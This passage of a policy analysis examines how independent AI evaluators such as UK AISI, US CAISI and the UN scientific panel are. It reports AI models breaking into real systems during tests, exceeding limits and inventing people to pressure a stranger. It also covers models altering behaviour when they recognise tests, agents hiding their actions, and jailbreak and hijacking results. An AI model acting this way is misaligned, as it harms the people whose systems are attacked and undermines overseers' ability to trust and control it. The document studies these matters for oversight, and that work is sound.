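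Preparing for an outside review can also reveal problems before the reviewer has read anything. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own cyber tests and found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems. While gathering material for METR in August, it found a fourth incident in records that the first search had missed. Anthropic describes this in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

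### AISI's account and Anthropic's

Anthropic published its own analysis of the AISI incident on 23 October, the same day as AISI's study. AISI would look better if the model was mainly to blame, and Anthropic would look better if the test was, so each organisation's criticisms of itself deserve extra weight.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) called the episode "a serious failure of alignment". AISI had already admitted the faults in its test. The basic facts in the two accounts are also compatible. Their counts differ because Anthropic includes only its own model (nine runs out of 43), while AISI includes all seven models (ten out of 122).

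Anthropic explained that faulty instructions had told the model the intended route was off limits, which made an honest solution very difficult and perhaps impossible. AISI stressed the runs in which the model had adequate instructions and still went outside the limits. Both accounts can be true, because the mistakes in the instructions didn't affect every run in the same way.

AISI and Anthropic disagree mainly about why newer Claude models attacked less often in replays of the test. *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (XenoSpectrum, 2026) reports that they differ over whether the improvement came from better training or from the models being more aware that they were being tested. AISI had found that the newer models said more often that they were in a test. Anthropic has a commercial reason to prefer the training explanation, though that doesn't make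 it wrong.

Greater access would not necessarily settle this. Rost (2026) argues in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that even complete access to a model's weights and training records doesn't solve the problem of models that recognise a test and adjust their behaviour. To tell the two explanations apart, testers would need a situation that the model believes is real but in which it can't hurt anyone. The July test came close to being believable because the model could have hurt someone.

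### Signs of independence

AISI's conduct after the access dispute suggests more independence than its formal position does. It named Anthropic's model in a damaging report in August and did not receive the next model before release. Less than two weeks after its access was reportedly restored in October, it said in a published study that Mythos 5 gave invalid reasons for attacking people. An assessor that had learned to keep quiet would probably have waited or written something vaguer. But Anthropic published its own analysis the same day, so AISI may have known that the company would not object.

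Parts of the trends report were also unwelcome, since companies don't like to hear that outsiders can get past their safeguards. That finding covered more than 30 models, which made it easier for each company to accept.

On 29 November 2026 AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to Burnham that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development (de Zoete and Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). They were "highly uncertain" but believed that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". They also wrote that current safety methods had "significant limitations", with no reliable proof that they would work on more powerful systems (reported in The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*,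 2026).

Burnham read two passages aloud to a committee of MPs the next day, and his office published the whole letter that afternoon. The letter was a blunt warning from a body whose introduction to its work begins with AI's benefits for economic growth. But the prime minister had reason to welcome it. He had promised in September to put AI at the top of Britain's agenda for its presidency of the G20 group of large economies, and he used the letter to introduce four principles for international talks. The announcement from the Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), went online ten minutes before the letter did.

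The letter also did not clearly set AISI against the companies. According to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), Burnham told the MPs that he had spoken to leading figures at the laboratories, including Anthropic, and that "even they" were becoming worried. Anthropic's chief executive had already called for governments to slow development. One of Burnham's principles was that independent experts should check how well developers manage risks, perhaps from inside the laboratories. AISI is an obvious candidate for that work, so it could gain from its own warning.

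The warning may still be correct, since AISI, the companies and the prime minister may all have reached the same conclusion from the same evidence. The uncertainty in the letter also makes it more credible, because a document written only to support a political launch would probably have sounded more confident. But the letter suited both its recipient and at least one of the companies, so it is a weak test of whether AISI would defy either. It would be a much stronger test if AISI had to tell Burnham that his four principles would not work.

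### What closeness buys

The best defence of AISI's arrangement is that a more distant body would know less. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in pre-release tests and with attracting skilled people to government despite the lower pay. The vulnerability figure comes from the annual report of AISI's parent department, which had a strong incentive to present it favourably. Even so, a flaw that a company fixes before launch can't hurt the public, and a researcher who first gets the model on launch day can't find the flaw early enough for that.

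The July incident supports the same argument. OpenAI correctly objected that AISI's conditions "do not reflect ordinary use", because AISI had a version without the usual filters, which most outsiders could not have obtained. TAB could not have learned from published material that Mythos 5 would invent people to put pressure on a stranger.

Working closely with AI companies seems to have given AISI knowledge without preventing it from publishing bad news, at least in the cases that outsiders can see. Outsiders can't see findings that AISI may have left out of its reports to keep a company's cooperation. An auditor with security clearance could check for such omissions by comparing AISI's private reports to companies with what the public later received.

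Cavanaugh and Camilleri think AISI should also become less dependent on early access. Other countries' institutes and independent evaluators already use Inspect, its free software for testing models, and AISI could develop it further whether or not Anthropic sends the next model. They would also like AISI to help build a British industry of private AI testers, by supporting new firms and helping to set the standards they must meet. That would give AISI work that no laboratory could stop. But AISI would then be promoting an industry whose quality it helped to judge, and many of the new firms' customers would presumably be AI companies.

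## The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation

AISI's American counterpart, the US AI Safety Institute in the Commerce Department, once published the same kind of report. In late 2024 the two institutes tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their release, according to AISI. In June 2025 the Trump administration turned the US institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI still tests American models, but the only assessments that NIST, the federal standards agency that houses it, lists from after the change are of Chinese models.

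### From safety to standards

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced the change on 3 June 2025. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that people had long used national security as a guise for "censorship and regulations". CAISI would still make voluntary agreements with AI companies and test their models for abilities that could threaten national security. Its new tasks were to compare American AI with that of "adversary" countries, track the use of foreign models, look for hidden backdoors in them, and oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

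The old institute tried to understand and define the risks of AI and advise on reducing them, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025). CAISI is to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Its list of tasks doesn't mention bias, or people losing control of AI. Heron's 30 successful attacks on waterworks would count as demonstrable, but the word could exclude risks that are hard to demonstrate before they happen, such as a later Heron hiding its mistakes from its operators. The staff seem to have some room to interpret this focus, because CAISI has since published advice on handling incidents that happen while companies train and test advanced models.

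Observers disagreed about how much had changed. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, saw the same core mission under a new name. Carvao (2025), in an opinion article on Harvard Kennedy School's website, saw a turn from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and global competition. The tests stayed largely the same, but their purpose shifted largely as Carvao described. CAISI became "industry's primary point of contact" in the government, a role that fits poorly with its task of looking for faults in the industry's products.

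The mandate is also a poor standard for judging industry capture. If a CAISI official lobbied against a European testing rule that American companies disliked, the official would be doing the job as Lutnick defined it.

### A small office with changing bosses

CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. OpenAI would be unlikely to ask for this if it feared CAISI's testing, although it may also prefer a well-funded voluntary tester to a regulator.

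CAISI lost two directors in 2026. The first, Collin Burns, lasted less than a week in April, according to 24matins' *Le patron des standards IA aux États-Unis s’en va* (2026), and ABC News says the government fired him. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then also became CAISI's acting head. CAISI still had no permanent director in November.

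The White House has meanwhile become more closely involved in CAISI's work. In October the administration planned to transfer three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying a report by The Information. They would answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology policy director, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A Commerce official said that Lutnick had invited both men to help manage CAISI six months earlier, so the White House was not simply taking the office from an unwilling department.

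In late September President Trump said he would officially rename artificial intelligence "superintelligence", according to IANS's *Trump plans to rename AI ‘superintelligence’* (2026). By mid-October CAISI had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The mandate on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* is almost word for word the one from 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

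| Decision | Who makes it at CAISI |
|---|---|
| Question | The president and the commerce secretary set priorities; the staff design the tests |
| Assessors | Government staff, under a director whom the administration can dismiss |
| Money | The federal government |
| Access | American companies, by voluntary agreement; anyone can download an open Chinese model |
| Text | CAISI writes its reports; the administration can stop their release |
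| Continuation | The commerce secretary changed the institute's name and mandate by announcement in 2025 |

### The DeepSeek evaluation of 2025

Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed CAISI to study advanced Chinese models and publish the results. On 30 September CAISI reported on R1, R1-0528 and V3.1, three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). Some were public, and CAISI had built others with universities and federal agencies. The table gives the main results from NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

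| Subject | Result |
|---|---|
| Ability | The best American model solved over 20% more software and hacking tasks than V3.1, DeepSeek's best |
| Cost | One American model cost 35% less on average than V3.1 for similar performance |
| Hijacking | Agents using R1-0528 were 12 times more likely to obey malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task |
| Jailbreaking | With a common trick for getting past safeguards, R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests; American models answered 8% |
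| Propaganda | DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives |

The jailbreaking gap is probably too wide for small differences in method to explain. But it comes from one jailbreaking technique, and another might have worked on the American models more often. The hijacking result is harder to interpret because NIST's announcement gives the ratio without the rates, and a failure that is twelve times as common could still be rare.

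The announcement overstated the cost result by claiming in a heading that DeepSeek's models cost more than comparable American ones. The figure compares only one DeepSeek model with one American model, GPT-5 mini. A buyer choosing between other pairs could have found the DeepSeek model cheaper.

The propaganda test shows how the choice of question can favour one side even when every count is accurate. CAISI checked models' answers for misleading claims made by the Chinese government, which a Chinese company has legal and political reasons to allow in its models' answers. A fair test of whether models repeat their own government's line would also have checked the American models for misleading claims made by the US government.

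Lutnick's claims went beyond all of these results. He said that "American AI dominates" and that the report showed "why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI had tested models from only one foreign company, so it had no evidence about, for example, French models. CAISI was more careful than Lutnick. MeriTalk noted that it called the results preliminary and said that including a model did not mean endorsing it.

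Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, hoped the report would win votes for a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). This political use doesn't count against the report's measurements, because a legislator who read that a model answered 94% of malicious requests would have a sensible reason to keep it off government laptops, whatever he already thought of China.

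### Later results that suited the Secretary less

CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro in the spring of 2026 had a similar target but better safeguards against choosing convenient evidence. CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) put the model about eight months behind the American frontier, whereas DeepSeek's figures implied a gap of about two months.

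To combine the benchmarks, CAISI borrowed a method from school examinations. It gives each model an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

CAISI then finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results, and rescales them so that every 200 points triples the odds of success. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800. On a task that DeepSeek V4 had an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would therefore succeed about 93% of the time.

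The eight-month gap depends heavily on which tasks CAISI included. On three mathematics benchmarks, DeepSeek V4 scored 96% or 97%, level with GPT-5.5 on one and at most three points behind on the others. On a programming test that CAISI built and kept private, DeepSeek V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. The gap was wider in hacking, though CAISI estimated DeepSeek's score from only some of the tasks. CAISI weighted five fields equally, which is reasonable for a general ranking but not much help to someone who only wants a model for mathematics.

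No company can have trained its model on the private test's questions, but outsiders can't rerun the test, so they have to trust CAISI. They are more likely to trust it if it also publishes results that its political superiors would rather not read, and this evaluation contained one. DeepSeek V4 was cheaper than the most cost-competitive American model on five of seven benchmarks, which NIST stated plainly in a heading. Across the seven, it ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive.

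In its July *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI judged that this model, from another Chinese company, was probably the most capable open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) in the world when it came out in June. CAISI rated its overall ability as similar to that of an American model released six months earlier, and its hacking ability as similar to that of one released four months earlier. These gaps seem smaller than Lutnick implied when, speaking of DeepSeek, he said American AI was leaving China "far behind". NIST (2026) also cautioned, as it had not in its 2025 announcement, that people who run an open-weight model themselves can get round its safeguards however well it resists jailbreaks.

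These reports suggest that CAISI's staff could measure honestly within an agenda they had not chosen, but don't show whether the staff could have published equally awkward findings about an American company.

### What the public learns about American models

The closest CAISI has come to this is a joint assessment with AISI of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compared it with American models whose safeguards were switched off. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, while the most capable American models completed 28.5. In a separate test with 41 software flaws, Kimi K3 never ran code of its own choosing on the target, the most serious kind of break-in, while the best American models did so 20 times on average.

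So the American models in the study were more dangerous at hacking. But in its account of the network test, NIST doesn't identify which American models reached 28.5 steps, so the account would be of little help to a hospital deciding which one to worry about. The comparison is also limited because the testers could run only some of their hacking tests on Kimi K3 as Moonshot hosted it. They estimated the model's overall hacking ability from a single benchmark.

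Access may explain part of the difference in treatment. DeepSeek can't stop CAISI from downloading its open models, so CAISI doesn't risk losing access by criticising them. CAISI needs the company's agreement to test most leading American models before release or without safeguards. It has such agreements with several companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes a partnership that combines national security tests with joint work on testing methods.

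Some findings reach the public through the companies. CyberScoop reported OpenAI's account of how government testers had helped it find two new vulnerabilities in its products. The work was useful, but OpenAI decided how to describe it.

The administration then told CAISI to stop publishing on the abilities of leading models, according to a report that Hsiao (2026) relayed in June in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*. ABC News wrote in November that CAISI had stopped publishing its research, but that is too broad, because the assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 both came out in July. NIST has since posted one of GLM-5.3, another Chinese model, and invited comments on draft guidance until February 2027. Either officials relaxed the order or it never covered Chinese models.

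### The secret review of unreleased models

In 2026 the White House was directly involved in decisions about new American models, while CAISI's role became harder to see. In June the government placed export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company responded by switching both off for every customer (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*). NIST's list contains no CAISI report on either model, so outsiders had no official test results to compare with the order.

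By July the administration was also deciding which organisations could use certain advanced models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CNBC's sources cited in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026). The companies had previously chosen these partners themselves. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed. In September the White House asked companies to withhold new models from British testers until American agencies had examined them, another sign that cooperation might not be voluntary in practice.

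The administration finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Tucker (2026), in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors*, had warned that month that the process could influence how companies develop advanced AI while many of its details stayed confidential. The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued for the documents and reached an agreement with the government in September. In November the Office of the National Cyber Director still declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

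CAISI's mandate covers unclassified tests and cooperation with the defence, energy and intelligence agencies. But without the framework, outsiders can't tell which agency examines which models, what result would cause concern, or what happens to a company that refuses. They can fill in the six decisions for CAISI's published work, but not for this review.

The arrangement gives the government more power over companies than AISI has, so it depends less on them for access. But the Commerce Department houses both CAISI and the bureau that administers export controls, and CAISI's founding statement says the two will cooperate. A company might reasonably worry that if it shows CAISI an alarming ability in an unreleased model, the department will restrict the model's sale, and so it might show as little as it can.

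### Priorities and results

An elected government can fairly answer the charge of politicisation by saying that it is entitled to set a public laboratory's priorities. The Action Plan was public, so people could see why CAISI was examining DeepSeek. CAISI also had good reason to do so, because downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000% between January and September 2025. British ministers had similarly narrowed AISI's remit, and few people would want civil servants to choose their own work regardless of elections.

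This reply justifies the choice of target, but it doesn't justify Lutnick's claim about foreign AI in general, or officials deciding which results to release after seeing them. Suppose CAISI tests Heron and a Chinese rival, both without safeguards, and Heron completes 30 attacks while the rival completes 12. If the government publishes only the rival's result, the number will be correct, but readers will worry about the wrong model.

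Security is a better argument for secrecy. A detailed account of how a model breaks into a network could help criminals, and naming the model that is best at such attacks might tell them which one to steal. But the Kimi K3 assessment included scores without instructions, so CAISI can evidently publish something useful at an acceptable risk. Security seems a weaker reason to keep the whole framework secret, since rules about who tests a model and when would be of little use to a hacker.

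Some people hope that working closer to the president will bring CAISI more money and prominence, according ABC News, and with $10 million a year it could use both. But its staff would also answer more directly to the people whose policies their results might embarrass. OTA could dispute Reagan's missile-defence plans because it worked for Congress. CAISI works only for the executive branch, so Bimber's theory would predict that its experts will find it harder to stay neutral.

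Critics also fear that the White House could tone down findings to please the technology industry. Trump gave them some cause when he asked AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" without explaining how his administration would check it. But his administration also put export controls on two of Anthropic's models and reportedly took over decisions about who could use others, and Anthropic is unlikely to have wanted either. The evidence from 2026 fits politicisation better than industry capture.

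## The International AI Safety Report and the UN scientific panel on AI

CAISI answers to a single administration, whereas dozens of governments support the two main international assessments of AI. Bimber argued that OTA's experts stayed neutral because power in Congress was divided. An assessor that has to satisfy thirty governments might have the same incentive to stay neutral. But if all thirty must accept the result, the assessor may have to cut whatever any one of them dislikes.

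### One commissioner and many supporters

The International AI Safety Report began at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. According to the UK government's *"State of the Science" Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), the European Union and 29 countries, including China and the United States, agreed to support a report on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI. The report would have a "narrowly defined scope", summarise existing research and make no policy recommendations. Britain commissioned it alone, as the summit's host. It chose the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio as chair and promised to supply the secretariat.

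The rules in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) gave Bengio the final say over the scope, the choice of writers and the content, down to the wording. Each government could nominate one person to an advisory panel that commented on drafts. If the panel couldn't agree, Bengio decided, and members who still objected could have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix. A government could therefore dissent from a finding through its nominee but couldn't have the finding removed.

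Many of the nominees were not independent scientists. The UK government's July 2025 membership list for the *International AI Safety Report* names 31 people, more than half of whom worked for governments or international organisations. The American nominee was a lawyer at the Commerce Department, and Japan's was a Sony executive.

The secretariat had more regular influence than the panel. Under the 2024 rules, it advised Bengio on whom to recruit, collated the panel's comments and coordinated the edits that followed. It is based in AISI, which is part of a British ministry. For the 2026 edition, nine people from AISI worked alongside five from Mila, the Montreal research institute that Bengio founded. Britain has agreed to provide the secretariat until governments find a permanent international home for it. The 2024 rules contain no budget and no provision for paying the writers.

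The UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), the web page for the first full edition, claims that there was "no industry or government influence over the content". This is an overstatement, since the same page praises the "valuable input" of industry leaders who reviewed the draft. Eighteen companies reviewed the 2026 edition, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It would be more accurate to say that no company or government could force a change. Governments had also influenced the report by setting its limits at Bletchley.

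### A narrower second edition

The first full edition, published in January 2025, covered the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks, and ways to reduce those risks. A program built only to score loan applications was outside its scope, even if the scores were unfair. The edition did cover bias, environmental damage, privacy and copyright as they related to general-purpose AI.

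Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) left those four subjects out of the second edition, published in February 2026, and concentrated on "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. The chapters cover crime, manipulation, cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, unreliable systems, loss of control, jobs and people's ability to make their own choices. This edition would cover Heron's attacks on waterworks but not the environmental effects of training Heron.

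*The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) credited the British-led project with accomplishing a great deal in a short time, but described its scope as narrow, its set of stakeholders as limited and its first mandate as short. The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report does not reply to this criticism directly, but defends its narrower scope on the grounds that rigorous analysis is especially valuable where uncertainty is high and that other bodies, including the new UN panel, can cover AI's broader effects.

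This division of labour is sensible if the other bodies do their part. But the UN panel had not yet met when the edition came out, and critics of the panel's first report complained that it, too, covered the everyday harms of existing AI much less thoroughly than catastrophic risk.

Because the report cannot make recommendations, its chapters end mostly by describing trade-offs, whereas OTA laid out policy options and their likely consequences. Bengio and colleagues write, for instance, that restricting AI in critical settings may reduce its benefits, while allowing it widely may increase the risk if safeguards prove inadequate. This is of limited help to a minister drafting a law, but it also gives a government that opposes the law little to object to. Description can come close to recommendation, however. In the same chapter, Bengio and colleagues write that policymakers working on loss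 of control "must prepare for a risk" of uncertain likelihood, which a sceptic could reasonably call advice.

Because the International AI Safety Report draws on existing research, it also depends on whoever had access to the models. Like the Californian group, it relies partly on companies' pre-release tests for evidence about biological weapons. Its evidence on whether models can copy themselves includes test results from AISI, which houses its secretariat. The writers didn't need a company's consent to cite this evidence, but the testers may have needed it to run the tests.

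### Experts who disagree about losing control

The report's rules require it to state where experts disagree and why. The most difficult case in the 2026 edition is loss of control, which Bengio and colleagues define as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, when regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. They write that some experts find outcomes as extreme as human extinction plausible, while others doubt them, either because they think AI will never develop the necessary abilities or because they expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour in time. The report cites six works for the first view and four for the second.

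Bengio and colleagues trace the dispute to different expectations about what future AI will be able to do, how it will tend to behave and where people will use it, and they review the evidence on each point. For example, models had switched off simulated oversight in laboratory tests but still failed at long tasks. Setting out the evidence is more useful than a compromise sentence both sides could sign, because readers can see what further evidence would strengthen either side's case.

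The International AI Safety Report doesn't estimate how many experts hold each view, so readers can't tell whether experts are evenly split or one view belongs to a small minority. It also concludes that loss of control "can therefore be understood" as a risk of uncertain likelihood and potentially extreme severity. A sceptic could accept this conclusion and still object to its effect, because calling the likelihood uncertain keeps loss of control on a minister's agenda, while calling it negligible would not.

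The edition's writers and advisers did not all share Bengio's outlook. His senior advisers included Geoffrey Hinton, who shares his concern that AI could threaten humanity's existence, and Arvind Narayanan, a well-known critic of exaggerated claims about AI. But Bengio had ultimate responsibility for the text.

### The American withdrawal

Every country represented at Bletchley except the United States had a nominee on the advisory panel for the 2026 edition. New Zealand, the European Union, the OECD and the UN had nominees too. Bengio confirmed that the United States had commented on earlier drafts but declined to back the final version. It isn't clear whether the administration disliked the contents or was simply withdrawing from another international project.

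Bengio published the report without American support. If it had needed unanimous approval, the American refusal could have stopped it or forced the writers to bargain over the wording. Backing the report committed the other governments to very little, because its disclaimer states that it doesn't necessarily represent their views.

Two ministers emphasised their own priorities in forewords to the report, but the forewords did not alter its chapters. Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, wrote about building trust, encouraging adoption and delivering prosperity. Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's technology minister, wrote about inclusion and fair access to computing power and data.

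### The UN panel's mandate

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI by consensus on 26 August 2025. The founding resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), calls for one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year, based on existing research, and also allows shorter thematic briefs. The panel covers AI's opportunities and impacts as well as its risks, so its mandate is much broader than the International AI Safety Report's.

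The main exclusion is military AI, and it became stricter during the negotiations. The June draft resolution (UN, 2025) "focuses on" non-military AI. The July draft (UN, 2025) extends the limit to the panel's own activities, and the Assembly adopted that wording. The panel could therefore study criminals who use Heron against waterworks, but not an army that does the same.

Governments found it harder to agree on how closely they should supervise the experts. Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, describes the dispute in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The bloc wanted governments to give the panel some administrative guidance and play a larger part in nominating experts. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. Almost everyone wanted to protect the panel from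 large technology companies. Governments couldn't agree on detailed principles, so they adopted a vague resolution that doesn't explain how the panel should set its own rules.

One outside proposal would have given politicians much more control. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggested an advisory council that could amend a report's wording by a two-thirds majority, to encourage "political buy-in". The resolution did not create such a council, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ* states that the panel's findings are "not subject to UN review or approval".

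### Members, money and the vote

An open call for panel members in autumn 2025 drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries. The Secretary-General, António Guterres, recommended 40 people to serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. No more than two could share a nationality or an employer, and none could work for the UN. Candidates had to disclose financial, professional and personal interests when nominated, and members must keep those disclosures up to date. The resolution doesn't require anyone to publish them. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, four members have their main jobs at big American technology companies.

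The United States insisted on a recorded vote when the list reached the Assembly on 12 February 2026. Its representative called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the UN's account of the meeting. The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against it, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the expert nominated by Russia, who it said had close links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank. The list included two Americans, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*, and the vote appointed them despite their government's opposition.

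Supporters wanted different things from the panel. China asked it to treat "capacity-building" as a core issue, which means helping countries develop their own AI skills and infrastructure. Britain urged its members to publish rules for using evidence and handling disagreement.

The panel depends on existing UN resources and voluntary donations, which the resolution says donors should make public. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) note in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the panel named its funders as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund built on technology wealth. The panel gave no amounts or conditions and published no declarations of members' interests. Tucker and colleagues stress that this isn't evidence of capture. They have their own connections to the subject, since Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that proposed the panel,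 and the outlet that published their article has received Omidyar money.

The choice of secretariat may also have disappointed some governments. Oweke writes that they were unwilling to give the job to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which has its own policy mandate, and preferred to draw on several UN agencies. The panel's FAQ shows that the office coordinates the secretariat anyway, with staff from two other agencies. The office's head, Amandeep Gill, was also the UN's nominee on the advisory panel for Bengio's report.

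| Decision | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|
| Question | The Bletchley mandate sets limits; the chair decides the scope within them | The General Assembly sets the field; the panel can choose topics for briefs |
| Assessors | Britain chose the chair, who appoints the writers | The Secretary-General proposes members; the Assembly appoints them |
| Money | Britain provides the secretariat, with help from Mila | UN resources and voluntary donations |
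| Access | Existing research | Existing research; no legal right to companies' records |
| Text | The chair has the final say | The panel, without UN approval |
| Continuation | Britain runs the secretariat until governments agree on a new home | The Assembly may review the mandate in 2027 |

### What the UN panel published

The members met for the first time on 3 March 2026 and elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel laureate, as co-chairs. They released a preliminary report on 1 July, days before a UN meeting on AI governance in Geneva. The report covered seven fields, from the economy and the environment to human rights and child safety. Its central warning was that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page. In a statement quoted in Xinhua's *UN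 scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), Bengio said science could not currently guarantee that increasingly capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm.

Some critics thought the panel tried too hard to make its report sound neutral. Tucker and colleagues complained of a "smoothed broad consensus" and wanted the report to show where the forty members disagreed and why, rather than just acknowledge that "no member endorses every point". They also wanted to know how the panel had ranked its topics, because the emphasis on frontier AI matched the research interests of some of its most prominent members.

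Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, found a similar problem in the report's definition of AI, which doesn't mention the people who develop and train the systems. The definition resembles earlier ones from the OECD and the EU, but Salvaggio argues that it obscures the role of developers more than they do. A regulator who borrows the definition may find it harder to say who is responsible for a harmful system. However, Salvaggio also quotes a passage in which the report does acknowledge people's role, naming "design and deployment decisions" among the primary drivers of harm.

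The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI was blunter in its first thematic brief, which covered AI agents that broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an OpenAI evaluation that summer. In its press release for the brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel concluded that basic cybersecurity practices "were overlooked". It warned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done.

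Bengio said that a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had come together in a real system. The International AI Safety Report had used nearly the same three conditions in February, when it judged that current systems lacked the abilities needed for loss of control. The July break-in was new evidence, but the UN brief and the February report also define loss of control differently. The brief counts any situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. The report requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible, and people did stop the Hugging Face attack. A minister who compared the two documents without checking the definitions could overestimate how much had changed.

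The brief came out quickly, as an "advance unedited version" timed for a gathering of world leaders. Oweke had pointed out in June that thematic briefs go through less scientific scrutiny than annual reports. Readers could miss that difference in scrutiny, as they did with Ashton Carter's missile-defence paper for OTA.

### The climate panel's approach

At the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, governments help define the questions, review drafts and approve the summary for policymakers line by line, while scientists remain responsible for assessing the evidence. Neither AI body gives governments this power over its text. If the AI reports worked the same way, the country where Heron's developer is based could hold up a sentence about Heron's 30 successful attacks until the scientists softened it. But a government that has approved a sentence can't easily dismiss it later as one scientist's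 opinion. The governments that backed the International AI Safety Report can still dismiss its findings that way. Climate assessments also take six to seven years, partly because experts and governments review drafts so extensively, and politics has made approval increasingly difficult, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

### Neutral, or acceptable to everyone?

The International AI Safety Report and the UN panel's report both contain serious warnings about an industry that American companies lead, even though the United States refused to back the first and voted against the membership of the panel behind the second. The warnings would probably have been much vaguer if the two bodies had published only what every government would accept. Compromise between governments is easier to see in the mandates, which rule out recommendations and, at the UN, military AI.

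The brief on the OpenAI incident is good evidence that a panel appointed by more than a hundred governments can criticise a powerful company by name. However, the company's home government already opposed the panel, and the governments that supported it had little to lose. A harder test would be an equally blunt brief about a Chinese company, or about a government that uses AI to watch its own citizens.

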